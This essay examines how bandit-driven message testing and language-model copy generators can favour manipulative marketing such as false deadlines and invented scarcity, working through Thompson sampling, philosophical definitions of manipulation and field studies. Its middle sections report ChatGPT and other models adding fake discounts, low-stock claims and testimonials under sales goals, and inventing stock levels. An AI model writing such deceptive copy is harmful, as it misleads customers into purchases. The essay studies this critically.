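# How automated message testing can select for manipulative marketing copy

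## How automated message testing works and what makes copy manipulative

Automated message testing chooses marketing copy by experiment. A company, charity or political campaign sends several versions of a message to different people, counts the responses to each, and lets software send the better-performing versions to more people. The messages may be emails, texts, advertisements or notices on a checkout page. The method suits the internet, where a business can show every visitor a different banner and record the result. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with a highway billboard, which every driver sees and which its owner might change once every few months.

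Automated message testing picks messages by their results. If an invented deadline sells more than a plain statement of the price, the software will send the invented deadline to more people, even though nobody told it to deceive anyone. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on what the software does and how manipulation is defined.

### The loop

In each round of testing, a generator writes variants, which are competing versions of the message. The generator can be a copywriter, a library of templates or a language model. The system sends each variant to a share of the recipients and records whether each person clicks, replies, buys or does nothing. The operator chooses one of these outcomes beforehand as the objective, which the system tries to maximise. The system then sends variants with good results to more people and weak ones to fewer. Finally, the generator writes new variants,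 often modelled on the winners, and the next round begins.

The testing system uses a message's wording only when the generator is writing. The rest of the time, it tracks each variant as a label with counts. Outcome selection means keeping a variant, sending it more often, or copying it because of those counts, regardless of its wording. The effects of this selection can compound over many rounds.

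Suppose a shop emails two variants of an offer, each to 10,000 randomly chosen people. The product and price are the same, but the variants differ in framing, the way a message presents an offer. Variant A states the offer plainly and sells to 200 recipients (2.0%). Variant B adds that the offer ends at midnight, which is false because the price will be the same tomorrow. It sells to 240 recipients (2.4%).

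### A/B tests

The shop has just run an A/B test, an experiment that sends different variants to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. Random assignment matters because if the shop had sent B only to its most loyal customers, their loyalty rather than the deadline might explain the extra 40 sales.

Chance could still produce a gap. To check, testers usually suppose that the two variants sell equally well and calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. That frequency is the p-value, and by convention testers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Here it is about 0.054, so by that standard the shop cannot yet claim that the false deadline sells better. Roughly 350 more recipients per variant, buying at the same rates, would make the result significant.

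When a result misses the threshold, somebody at the shop has to decide what to do next. They might keep testing to be cautious, or hastily switch to B because 240 is more than 200. Either way, they may reread the two emails while deciding.

### Bandits and Thompson sampling

A bandit algorithm removes that pause by shifting traffic towards better-performing variants while the test is still running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines does not know which pays best, and any coin used to test the others can't go into the one that looks best so far. For an advertiser, the machines are variants and the payout is a click or a sale.

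The obvious "greedy" rule, which sends whichever variant has the best record so far, can get stuck on a worse one. Russo and colleagues describe three options with true success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, each starting from an estimate of 50%. If the worst option succeeds on its first two tries, the greedy rule keeps choosing it. Its estimate settles near 70%, while the estimates for the better options stay at 50% because the rule never tries them.

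Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, avoids the trap by adding a controlled amount of chance. For outcomes that are either a sale or no sale, it works like this:

1. Give each variant a probability distribution over its unknown sales rate. The standard choice is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. Setting both to 1 treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.
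2. When the next recipient comes up, draw one random rate from each variant's distribution.
3. Send the variant whose draw is highest.
4. Wait for the outcome. After a sale, add 1 to that variant's α; after no sale, add 1 to its β. Leave the other variants alone.
5. Go back to step 2.

The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as the counts grow. A barely tested variant has a wide curve, so some of its draws are the highest and it gets more trials. A variant with a long, poor record has a narrow curve centered on a low success rate and almost never produces the highest draw. Russo and colleagues give an example of three options with 600 successes in 1,000 tries, 400 in 1,000, and 2 in 5. Thompson sampling picks these options next with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%. The second and third have the same observed success rate, but only the third is uncertain enough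 to be worth testing again.

Suppose the shop hands its results to Thompson sampling after the even split.

| | Variant A (plain) | Variant B (false deadline) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients so far | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sales | 200 | 240 |
| Distribution over the sales rate | beta(201, 9801) | beta(241, 9761) |
| Share of the next messages | about 3% | about 97% |

The last row comes from comparing the two curves. Their means are 0.0201 and 0.0241, and the difference between a draw from one and a draw from the other has a standard deviation of about 0.00208. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

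$$P(\theta_B > \theta_A \mid \text{data}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{0.0241-0.0201}{0.00208}\right) \approx \Phi(1.92) \approx 0.97$$

This is the probability that B really sells better, given the data and the flat starting assumption. It is also the probability that B's draw beats A's, since the draws come from the same two curves. So about 97% of the next recipients get the false deadline, and that share changes again as their results come in.

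The A/B test and the bandit are using the same evidence here. Half of the two-sided p-value is 0.027, which is almost exactly the 3% chance that Thompson sampling picks the plain message. But the significance test gives no positive result until the evidence passes a fixed threshold, while the bandit shifts traffic in proportion to the evidence from early on. After only 1,000 recipients per message, with 20 sales for the plain message and 24 for the false deadline, Thompson sampling would already send about 72% of the next messages with the false deadline, even though the difference is far from statistically significant. This appeals to businesses because it wastes fewer messages on the version that probably sells less.

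A second common family of bandits uses the upper-confidence-bound rule, which *Upper Confidence Bound (UCB)*, a set of course notes, describes as optimism under uncertainty. The rule scores each variant by an optimistic estimate of its rate and always sends the top scorer. One textbook score is the observed rate plus √(2 ln t / n), where t counts all messages so far and n counts those that carried this variant. The bonus shrinks as a variant gets more trials. With equal trials, A and B get equal bonuses, so B's higher observed rate gives it the top score and the next email carries the false deadline. But the bonus is about 4.5 percentage points and the gap between the observed rates is only 0.4, so this version of the rule would move traffic to B far more slowly than Thompson sampling does. Both methods end up favouring B if it keeps selling better.

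### What counts as manipulative copy

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into three rough groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure.

The best-known account for digital settings belongs to the first group and treats manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. Influence is covert when the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was influencing them. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly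 removes the alternatives.

Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation. In their example, someone who wants their partner to clean the house falsely says that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner then makes a rational decision based on a false belief. The midnight deadline works the same way. A customer who wants the product and buys at once because they believe the offer is about to end is reasoning well from a premise that the shop made up. The customer knows that the shop's email is meant to sell something, but cannot see that the reason to hurry is false.

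That distinction matters because some definitions of AI manipulation, such as the one in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), require covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. Under a strict reading, the shop would not count as manipulative, since its objective is obvious.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks the emphasis on secrecy is a mistake. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he collects cases where the influence is in plain view. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear. She may know exactly what he is doing, but she cancels anyway. Klenk also objects that if a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to pride, the hidden-influence view seems to imply that no manipulation took place, although the salesman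 did exactly what he would have done with a more gullible buyer. Susser and colleagues can answer this second objection better than Klenk allows, because they call attempted covertness the central feature of manipulation and require actual covertness only when it succeeds. The guilt trip is still a problem for them, because they say overt guilt-tripping is usually a covert attempt that has failed, and the father never tried to hide anything.

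Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method of bringing that about while disregarding whether it reveals to that person any reasons they have for going along. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk changes the label to "indifference" because "careless" made people picture someone lazy rather than a schemer.

Klenk's account describes outcome selection uncomfortably well. The bandit favours variant B because of its 40 extra sales, whether or not the text gave readers a reason to buy. But it would have favoured the plain message for the same reason if that had sold more. If a shop picks its copy purely by sales, Klenk's account makes the choice manipulative even when the winning text is a sober list of product features. Klenk accepts that his view makes much of ordinary commerce manipulative, and replies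 that manipulation is not always wrong. That may be right, but the account is still better at describing a selection process than at distinguishing manipulative emails from others.

A cruder definition works better for sorting emails. Manipulative copy is text that gets a response by deceiving readers, or by pressure that bypasses their judgement. Joel Rudinow defended an either-or definition of this general kind in 1978. The usual objection is that such a definition doesn't explain what its two halves have in common. Although that is a serious gap in a theory of manipulation, it is acceptable in a rule for reading marketing copy.

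### Deadlines and emotional pressure

"This offer ends at midnight" gives a customer who planned to think it over until the weekend a good reason to decide sooner, if the price really does go up at midnight. If the price stays the same, the sentence takes away thinking time that she was entitled to. False urgency is a stated deadline that does not exist, and false scarcity is an untrue claim that stock is low, such as "only three left" when the warehouse is full.

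The two emails can match word for word even though one is false because of the shop's pricing plans. Those plans don't appear in the text, so neither a careful reader nor software can identify the false email from the message alone.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that true statements can also manipulate. Their example is someone who tells you about recent, real plane crashes to keep you off a plane. A shop could likewise make its midnight deadline true by raising the price for a day, purely to hurry people. Nothing in the email would then be false, and whether it still counts as manipulative depends on how much weight one gives to pressure.

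Emotional pressure is the harder part of the definition, because a line like "Don't let your family down" makes no claim that could be false. Fear alone can't be the test, since graphic warnings about smoking frighten people without obviously manipulating them, even when they contain no new information. Robert Noggle suggests that beliefs, attention and emotions each have standards, and that manipulation tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion falls short when it doesn't fit the situation. By that test, some fear is appropriate in an advertisement for smoke alarms, but the same fear is not appropriate in one for a phone case. Judging fit requires knowing the product and the reader, and people will disagree about the results. They should disagree much less about a fake deadline, which makes it a good running example.

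### What "without intent" means

After 20,000 emails, Thompson sampling has stored only four numbers about the shop's campaign: 201, 9801, 241 and 9761. It receives a variant's identifier and an outcome, then updates a count. If the texts of the two emails were swapped but the responses stayed the same, every later calculation would be the same. The algorithm has no representation of whether an email mentions a deadline or whether that deadline is false.

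Human intentions are present elsewhere in the loop, since someone chose sales as the objective. But that person may never have read variant B, and the generator may have produced it as one of fifty variants. Carroll and colleagues wrote about this kind of situation, in which a system may manipulate people although its designers did not mean it to. They describe manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

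An incentive exists when a behaviour raises the reward that the system gets. Carroll and colleagues adopt a more technical version, in which a diagram of causes and effects must contain a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the effect in question. In the shop's case, the system sends variant B, the reader comes to believe that the offer is ending, the reader buys, and the reward goes up. The shop's system clearly meets this criterion, and would meet it even if it had never sent variant B, because an incentive can exist without the system acting on it.

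Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change what they do or believe. Recipients know that they are reading an advertisement, but they don't know that the deadline is false, and probably don't know that an algorithm chose this version because it sold better. Carroll and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general which of these kinds of ignorance should count. Not knowing that a deadline is false is enough to make the tactic covert, because the claim loses its force once a reader knows it is untrue. Copy that works by guilt or fear is less clearly covert, since readers can often notice the pressure. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but says that relying on it backfires in some cases.

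Harm is harder to determine. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. If the deadline caused all 40 extra sales in the example, some of those buyers may be pleased with what they bought and others may regret it, but the test counts both as sales. The 200 or so who would have bought anyway may have lost only an evening to think. So the false deadline has plausibly harmed some people, but the test data cannot show how many or how badly. Even if the email harmed no one, it might still be unacceptable. Most philosophers who write on the subject think that manipulation can wrong people even when it benefits them.

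Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can make sense of what it does as the result of reasoning or planning about how its actions will affect a goal. Nothing like a human mind is necessary for that. They review several ways to make the definition precise, and the result for the bandit depends on which test one applies and what one supposes it to intend.

Under a test from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a system intended an action if it performed the action, had an alternative, and could not have done better with another option, according to its own model and goals. Sending variant B meets this test. A related test, from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The bandit meets this one too, since it would shift traffic away from the false deadline if the deadline stopped producing sales. This responsiveness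 also distinguishes its behavior from an accident. The first few thousand emails with the false deadline were exploration, but a 97% share is a systematic pattern.

Hal Ashton's basic definition of intent, which draws on criminal law, requires that a system can observe when a result occurs and foresees that its action will cause it. A sale meets both conditions, at least loosely, but a reader's false belief meets neither because the data doesn't record beliefs. The bandit increases sales by deceiving readers, but it cannot detect the deception. On the thin reading, where intending the sale is enough, the shop's system meets all four criteria, though harm is the least certain. If the deception itself must be intended, the system fails the intent criterion, and it also fails the full definition of Susser and colleagues unless some person in the loop knew that the deadline was false.

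Carroll and colleagues note that a definition of manipulation without intent includes accidents, while one that requires intent depends on something nobody has an agreed way to measure. They also say firmly that talk of a system's intent does not excuse its designers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulation needs only "a combination of intent and recklessness", that is, the aim of getting people to do what one wants and recklessness about how one does it. An operator who sets sales as the objective, connects a generator and reads none of the output fits that description fairly well.

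## How language models supply the variants

The shop's bandit could favour the false deadline only because variant B was in the pool. A copywriter might have put it there on purpose, but a language model can write a false deadline into a variant even when nobody asks for one.

### Sales patterns in the training text

Language models learn to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which contains a great deal of sales copy. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns (also called deceptive designs), which are design tricks that steer people into choices that benefit the business at their expense. *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024) cites the crawl's estimate that at least 11.1% of the sites used such tricks, and that prominent sites were more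 likely to. Human designers copy successful shops, and Krauß and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the same pages may reproduce those shops' practices too.

Some shops bought ready-made tools for deceiving customers. One vendor found in the 2019 crawl had a web page titled "Fake it till you make it", which described how its product could help create fake orders. A plug-in for the WooCommerce shop platform was also advertised as generating fake orders for whichever products the owner selected.

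Marketers still normally write short messages from templates. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a survey of 28 sources by an independent researcher, finds that most working notification systems fill slots in fixed sentences. A template like "Only [number] left" is always true if the number comes from the stock database, but meaningless if someone typed in a fixed number. A reviewer can find out which by checking the template and the source of its number. A language model writes the number as part of each sentence, so the reviewer would have to check every sentence.

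### What ChatGPT added to sell more shoes

Krauß and colleagues recruited 20 people with some web-development experience and had each build a page for an invented shoe company using ChatGPT. Half made a product catalogue and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Over two further rounds, the catalogue group asked ChatGPT to get more customers to prefer the company's own shoe, and the checkout group asked it to get more customers to sign up. Participants could state the business goal but not how to reach it. The researchers threw out sessions in which someone named a design element, told ChatGPT how to change one, or used words such as "force".

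Six of the 20 first drafts contained a deceptive design, mostly a matter of giving one product a more eye-catching place. All 20 final pages contained at least one, and the average was five. The patterns that rely on wording were almost entirely new:

| Pattern | Count in first drafts | Count in final pages |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts, possibly fake | 0 | 18 |
| Limited-time messages | 0 | 11 |
| Testimonials | 0 | 11 |
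| Low-stock messages | 0 | 7 |
| Claims of high demand | 0 | 6 |
| Countdown timers | 0 | 2 |

ChatGPT explicitly stated the purpose of its suggestions. One reply proposed messages such as "Only a few left!" to create "a fear of missing out". Another suggested "Over 10,000 units sold!" for a shoe that did not exist. Fast Company Middle East reports that only one response in the study included a warning, about a pre-ticked newsletter box, and that a follow-up with Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave broadly similar results. Only four participants raised concerns.

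A web designer could defend "Only a few left!" on these pages as placeholder text that the client will later replace with something accurate. That defence is fair if a client reads the page before it goes live, but an automated loop may show the placeholder text to customers.

The study can't show how much of the increase came from the sales goal, because no group went through two rounds of revision without one. Revising a page tends to add things to it, and some of those additions might have been deceptive even without a sales goal. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does include a comparison without a sales goal. Four models generated 15 kinds of shop component, such as a search panel or a banner with current deals, under three sets of instructions, with six attempts at each combination. Interaction designers then labelled the resulting 1,080 components by hand. With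 no stated priority, 52.5% of the components contained a deceptive design. The share rose to 68.3% when the instructions added nine business goals, such as maximising revenue and conversion rate, none of which mentioned pressure or deception. Asking the models to prioritise usability instead gave 46.7%, not significantly different from the baseline.

These percentages exaggerate the problem for written copy. About 63% of the instances the designers labelled were visual tricks or missing information, such as a red button or a sign-up form with no privacy notice. They judged some of the colours deceptive partly because the models, when asked to explain their choices, wrote that red would create urgency. Only 14% of the instances were social engineering, the category that includes loss warnings and scarcity claims, compared with 91% on the human-designed sites in the 2019 crawl. The gap is probably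 smaller than it looks, because the two studies collected and labelled their material differently, and Chen and colleagues note that isolated components give a model less room for things like customer endorsements. Still, the comparison is no evidence that models use verbal pressure more than human-designed shops do.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether added instructions would make two of the models produce fewer deceptive designs. On a smaller set of components, the rate of deceptive designs was 54.2% at baseline, 48.6% with a plain instruction to avoid them, and 38.9% with a list of twelve human values. These differences were not statistically significant. All the models in both studies now have successors, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

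### How a model writes a false claim by accident

All 72 deal banners in Chen and colleagues' study contained a deceptive design, the highest rate in the study. The researchers asked the model for a banner showing current deals and told it not to use placeholder text, but gave it no deals to show, so it had to make up any discount or end date.

Marketing prompts can easily create the same problem. Suppose the shop tells its generator to write ten subject lines for the spring sale and to "try urgency" in some of them, but leaves out the sale's end date. Urgent sales copy usually contains a deadline, so the model is likely to write "Ends tonight" whether the sale ends that day or in June. The line would be true only by luck, and it could be false without anyone at the shop having decided to lie.

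Models can also invent stock levels. Agrawal gives the example of a model that writes "Only 1 left!" when the warehouse has plenty. Another of Agrawal's sample messages reminds a customer about some running shoes, adding that they are in stock and that the customer is $12 short of free shipping. The message is good if the system has given the model the stock level and the value of the basket, but otherwise both claims are guesses. The same problem can appear even in a survey that warns about false scarcity. One of its example notifications recommends a new Thai restaurant with a green curry that "regulars say rivals your usual place". A new restaurant may not have regulars, and unless the system has reviews that support this claim, the model has made it up.

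Some systems build the request for urgency into the software. Agrawal describes an online retailer's system that chose among urgency, value, social proof and novelty based on the customer's segment and past responses, and reports 12.5% more clicks and 8.3% more conversions. As described, the choice doesn't depend on the sale, so a customer who responded to urgency last month may get an urgent message this month even if nothing about the sale is urgent.

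A similar problem arose in a health study with nothing to sell. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write daily messages encouraging people to exercise. The prompt let the model use social comparison and gave it a sample line claiming that many others in the user's group were meeting their walking goals. The inputs covered the user's confidence, sensitivity to social pressure, motivational style and written reflections, but not how the group was doing. The prompt also told the model to avoid assumptions that the data did not support, which is hard to reconcile with the sample line.

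### Copying past winners

An obvious way to improve the pool is to give the generator last month's best emails and ask for more like them, but test results show only which emails won, not why. MSI's *Optimizing Marketing Content* warns that A/B tests may therefore optimise for "click bait", and recommends having language models first propose and test hypotheses about how audiences react. In the shop's case, the generator would be given two emails with the same product and price, and the midnight deadline would be the only visible reason for B's success, so the next ten emails would likely have deadlines too.

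Copying can also make true claims false. Suppose a March sale ended on the 31st, and the subject line "last day" was both true and successful. If a model reuses that line in April for an offer with no end date, the line is false.

Better analysis could narrow down which part of a winning message made it succeed. *Estimating Marketing Component Effects* estimates the separate effects of individual deal components and personalised content in the subject lines of promotional emails. A firm that wants to stop using a pressure tactic can use such estimates to see how much it would lose by stopping, but a firm can just as easily use them to justify putting the tactic in every email.

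### Narrow generators and exploring bandits

If a model has strong habits, fifty variants may amount to one idea in fifty wordings. Hofer and colleagues' study is useful here because it compared models and bandits choosing from the same short menu. It had 54 active participants, mostly university students, over four weeks. The menu had four techniques: tracking one's own activity, gain framing (the benefits of a walk), loss framing (the health risks of skipping it), and social comparison. Each day the system picked one of five methods at random:

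- a random technique with a fixed template
- a bandit's choice of technique with a fixed template
- a model's choice of technique, with the model writing the message
- the same, with the user's earlier messages in the prompt
- a bandit's choice of technique, with the model writing the message

Participants rated each message for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the bandits learned from those ratings.

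When the models chose the technique, they picked gain framing 60–70% of the time. The bandits, which used Thompson sampling, spread their choices more evenly across the four techniques. Messages written by a model received average ratings of about 3.8 or 3.9 with either method, while the templates averaged 2.6 to 2.8.

Hofer and colleagues attribute part of the models' concentration to a feedback loop, in which earlier messages in the prompt reinforced the first choices. That can't be the main explanation, because the model that was given no earlier messages was just as concentrated. The instructions in the prompt may explain more. They linked a positive score on one personality measure to gain framing, so if most participants had positive scores, the model may have been following instructions.

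Whatever its source, the tendency was fairly benign. The models' messages mostly described what a walk would do for people, and rarely what would happen if they didn't take one. Participants also rated gain-framed messages highest, at 3.74, and loss-framed ones lowest, at 2.93. This is some evidence that language models don't always use fear to motivate people, although writing health messages is very different from writing to meet a sales target.

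The bandits still sent some loss-framed messages as part of their exploration. Here the result was only a few unhelpful notifications, but an operator who includes a fear-based option for variety ensures that some frightening messages will go out, even if the model would rarely have written them unprompted. A bandit rewarded for clicks rather than helpfulness could easily learn that frightening messages get more clicks.

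### Screening variants before and during sending

A model can write variants faster than a business can test them, so researchers have looked for ways to discard the weak ones early, such as asking a language model which will win. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) tested this approach on 17,681 headline tests from the news publisher Upworthy, covering 3.7 million clicks. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing at picking the headline with the highest click rate, and GPT-4 was right about 38–40% of the time. A small open model, Llama-3-8B, reached 46.9% after further training on Upworthy's results. Ye and colleagues consider even that only marginally better than chance.

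A weak prediction can still be useful as a starting point. LOLA, short for "LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm", works as follows:

1. A trained model predicts each variant's click rate.
2. The system treats the prediction as if it came from a batch of messages it had already sent. A predicted rate of 1% might count as 10 clicks from 1,000 messages.
3. A bandit starts from those imaginary counts and updates them with real responses.

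The size of the imaginary batch determines how much weight the system gives the prediction, and Ye and colleagues tune it on earlier tests. They mainly use an upper-confidence-bound bandit but also describe a version with Thompson sampling, which is easy to apply to the shop. Suppose the model predicts sales rates of 2.0% for the plain message and 2.4% for the false deadline, and each prediction counts as 1,000 emails. The Thompson sampling bandit then starts as if 1,000 real emails of each kind had produced those rates, and it sends the false deadline to about 72% of the first recipients, before any customer has responded.

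In simulations on the Upworthy data, LOLA gained 8–9% more clicks than ordinary A/B testing when there was little traffic, and 4–5% more when there was plenty. It beat a plain bandit by 6–7% and 2–3%, respectively. These are modest improvements from 2024 models, and a better predictor should produce larger ones. Because it trains on past clicks, it should also be better at identifying which pressure tactics worked.

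The *Journal of Marketing Research* published a more cautious method online on 3 August 2026. Salvador (2026), in *AI marketing needs customer evidence and human judgement, researchers say*, reports that its email application covered 3.3 million observations across 34 campaigns. A language model converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning. Wreetabrata Kar, a marketing professor at Penn State who worked on the study, compares this to placing messages on a map, where two emails offering free shipping sit close together even if their wording differs. The system links positions on the map to past customer responses and uses those links to predict the effect of a new message. If a new message is too far from anything the company has sent, the system makes no prediction and leaves the message for a live test. According to the study, the method predicts better than standard approaches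 and also produces better results in real use.

The method could not predict how a retailer's birthday greeting would do because it looked so unlike the usual promotions, but the greeting had the strongest effect on spending. When the researchers gave an AI model a list of elements such as discounts and free shipping and asked for its five best emails, it chose ones that the method predicted would do badly. Salvador points out that this was a prediction and not a measured loss. If the prediction is right, a model that supplies plenty of persuasive copy may still be bad at identifying which copy persuades, and customers' responses mostly determine which copy is selected.

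The map is limited as a filter for manipulative copy because it places true and false midnight deadlines with the same wording at exactly the same point. If a company has relied on "last chance" emails for years, another one will resemble them closely enough to get a confident prediction and may skip the live test, while an unusually plain message would have to go through one.

Other researchers want to use the screening to guide the writing. *Leveraging semantic similarity for experimentation with AI-generated treatments* proposes a similar map, learned from how different people respond, that could be used to guide a model towards useful new variants and to decide who receives them. The evidence for it so far comes from numerical experiments.

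### Generated messages in use

Several large companies already send messages written by language models. Agrawal's survey covers PushGen, a social media system that generates candidate notifications and ranks them by predicted clicks and by how different they are from what the user has recently received. It reportedly raised click rates by 14.08%. DoorDash, the food delivery company, claims a 1.8% gain in engagement from a cleaner comparison, in which the recommended item stayed the same and only the framing changed. Agrawal cautions that company reports like this one often leave out experimental controls or statistical detail. Across the survey, the gains were 8–14.5% when models replaced fixed templates and only 1–2.5% when they replaced well-tuned slot-filling. Many of the systems also changed their targeting or timing, so the wording may account for only part of these gains.

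Large consumer platforms send between millions and billions of notifications a day, according to Agrawal, so staff can approve a prompt, a template or a set of rules but cannot read every message. The email method in the *Journal of Marketing Research* is designed for a much slower process, in which marketers choose the ingredients, decide how unusual a message can be before it needs a test, and pick the final version themselves.

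## Which framings people respond to in field tests

A testing system that keeps whatever gets the most responses will spread manipulative copy only if people respond to it more than to other copy, which may depend on the framing. The most useful evidence comes from field tests, in which researchers send different messages to real customers, readers or patients and record what they do. Laboratory studies are more common, but most ask people what they would buy instead of watching them buy it.

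### Scarcity and urgency in online shops

The largest relevant collection of tests comes from Qubit, a company that sold website testing and personalisation to retailers. In *What works in e-commerce*, Qubit employees Browne and Swarbrick Jones (2017) analysed more than 6,700 experiments, mainly from retail and travel sites. They sorted about 2,600 of the experiments into 29 kinds of change and estimated how much each kind altered revenue per visitor.

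| Change to the website | Average effect on revenue per visitor |
|---|---|
| Scarcity (pointing out items that are low in stock) | +2.9% |
| Social proof (showing what is popular with other customers) | +2.3% |
| Urgency (a time limit) | +1.5% |
| Page redesigns | +0.2% |
| Changes to buttons | −0.2% |
| Changes to navigation | −0.2% |

InternetRetailing's *Personalisation and optimisation hold key to significant ecommerce growth* reported the three gains together, and the figures for cosmetic changes come from VentureBeat. Taken at face value, these results support the premise fairly well. A retailer could expect more from adding a line about low stock than from redesigning the page.

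Qubit had a clear interest in these results, as VentureBeat noted, and one of its vice presidents used them to argue that retailers should buy more personalisation. However, the accounting firm PwC checked the data and method independently. The gains apply only to visitors who were in a test, so if a shop shows low-stock messages on a tenth of its pages, its total revenue will not rise by 2.9%. VentureBeat also gave the averages without margins of error, so the ranking of scarcity above urgency may not be reliable.

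For this question, the biggest limitation is that the averages combine true and false claims, so the 2.9% includes any invented low-stock messages along with the accurate ones.

The gains also look large by the standards of the field. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) examined a published claim that rounding the corners of square buttons raised clicks by 55%. Much larger tests found little or no effect. They attribute the difference to the "winner's curse", which arises when a test has too few participants to detect an effect reliably, so that only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance. Several of the researchers have reviewed thousands of tests at large companies, and in the March 2026 version, Kohavi et al. put typical gains at under 1% and say they rarely exceed 2 or 3%. An *average* of 2.9% for scarcity would therefore be remarkable, so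 either low-stock messages are among the best things a shop can test or something has inflated the estimate.

By this standard the invented shop in the running example was very lucky, since its false deadline raised sales by 20%, from 2.0% of recipients to 2.4%. Suppose the true gain were 2.9%, which would take the rate from 2.0% to only 2.058%. The number of recipients per variant that gives an 80% chance of a significant result is about

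$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_B-p_A)^2}$$

where p_A and p_B are the two sales rates. Here that comes to about 930,000. For a gain of 1.5%, the urgency figure, it is about 3.4 million.

With the 10,000 recipients per variant in the example and a true gain of 2.9%, the false deadline would outsell the plain message only about six times in ten. If the plain message again sold to 200 people, the deadline's observed gain would have to be just over 20%, about seven times the true gain, to be statistically significant. A small business that tests urgency on a few thousand customers is therefore mostly measuring chance, and may conclude that deadlines work much better than they do. A platform that sends millions of notifications a day can detect the real difference.

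*Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail* reports a much larger effect for scarcity that was presumably genuine. An online retailer began telling customers when a product was running low. The researchers paired each such product with a similar one of the same brand, category, price range and popularity, and compared how their sales changed. Disclosure raised hourly sales by 13.6%. It also raised the return rate by 17.0%, so hourly sales net of returns grew by 12.5%.

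This was a matched comparison, not a randomised test, so some unnoticed difference between the products could account for part of the gain. It also measured sales of individual products, while Qubit measured revenue per visitor. A customer who buys the scarce shirt instead of another shirt increases the scarce shirt's sales but not revenue per visitor. Still, the returns suggest that even a true low-stock notice pushes some people into purchases they don't want to keep. A test that counts orders at the checkout would miss this, along with other delayed effects such as unsubscribes.

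### What people say they would buy

Academic research on scarcity is older and larger than the record of online tests, and two recent meta-analyses, which pool results from many earlier studies, cover most of the same topics. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 416 results from 131 studies. Scarcity raised people's stated intention to buy by 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.37), which means the average person who saw a scarcity message was keener to buy than about 62% of those who did not.

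Barton and colleagues separated scarcity into demand-based (other customers have nearly bought it out), supply-based (the maker produced only a few) and time-based (the offer has a deadline). Averaged over all products, the three did not differ significantly. The differences appeared when they split the results by the kind of product:

| Kind of product | Demand-based | Supply-based | Time-based |
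|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bought for pleasure | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Of little personal importance to the buyer | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Of great personal importance to the buyer | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

So a deadline may work well for concert tickets and have no effect for printer cables. If so, a bandit algorithm choosing copy for printer cables would not tend to favour the deadline, though it might well favour a claim that the cables are nearly sold out. But the estimate for deadlines on practical products rests on only six results, and its interval, from −0.26 to 0.29, includes meaningful effects in either direction.

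The split by brand familiarity is more relevant to cold outreach, where the recipient may never have heard of the sender. Scarcity had about twice the effect for unfamiliar brands (0.41) as for familiar ones (0.21). Barton and colleagues suggest that people who know nothing about a brand fall back on cues like scarcity to judge it. If so, a new company would gain more from claiming that stock is low than an established one would, and it also has less reputation to lose if the claim is false.

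These results mostly measure what people say rather than what they do. Of the 193 results on buying intentions, 178 came from hypothetical situations and 152 from student samples. The 15 results from actual situations averaged 0.35, which is reassuring, although the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.61. Laboratory participants also have little reason to doubt a deadline, because it is part of the scenario. A customer who receives six emails saying that time is running out may be harder to persuade.

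*A meta-analysis on the effects of product scarcity* (Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, 2023) pooled 335 results from 37 articles and reached a similar overall figure, 0.28. Limited quantity (0.29) and limited time (0.40) both made people more inclined to buy, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Qubit's averages put stock messages ahead of time limits, while the meta-analysis's estimate was higher for time limits, so it is unclear which is stronger.

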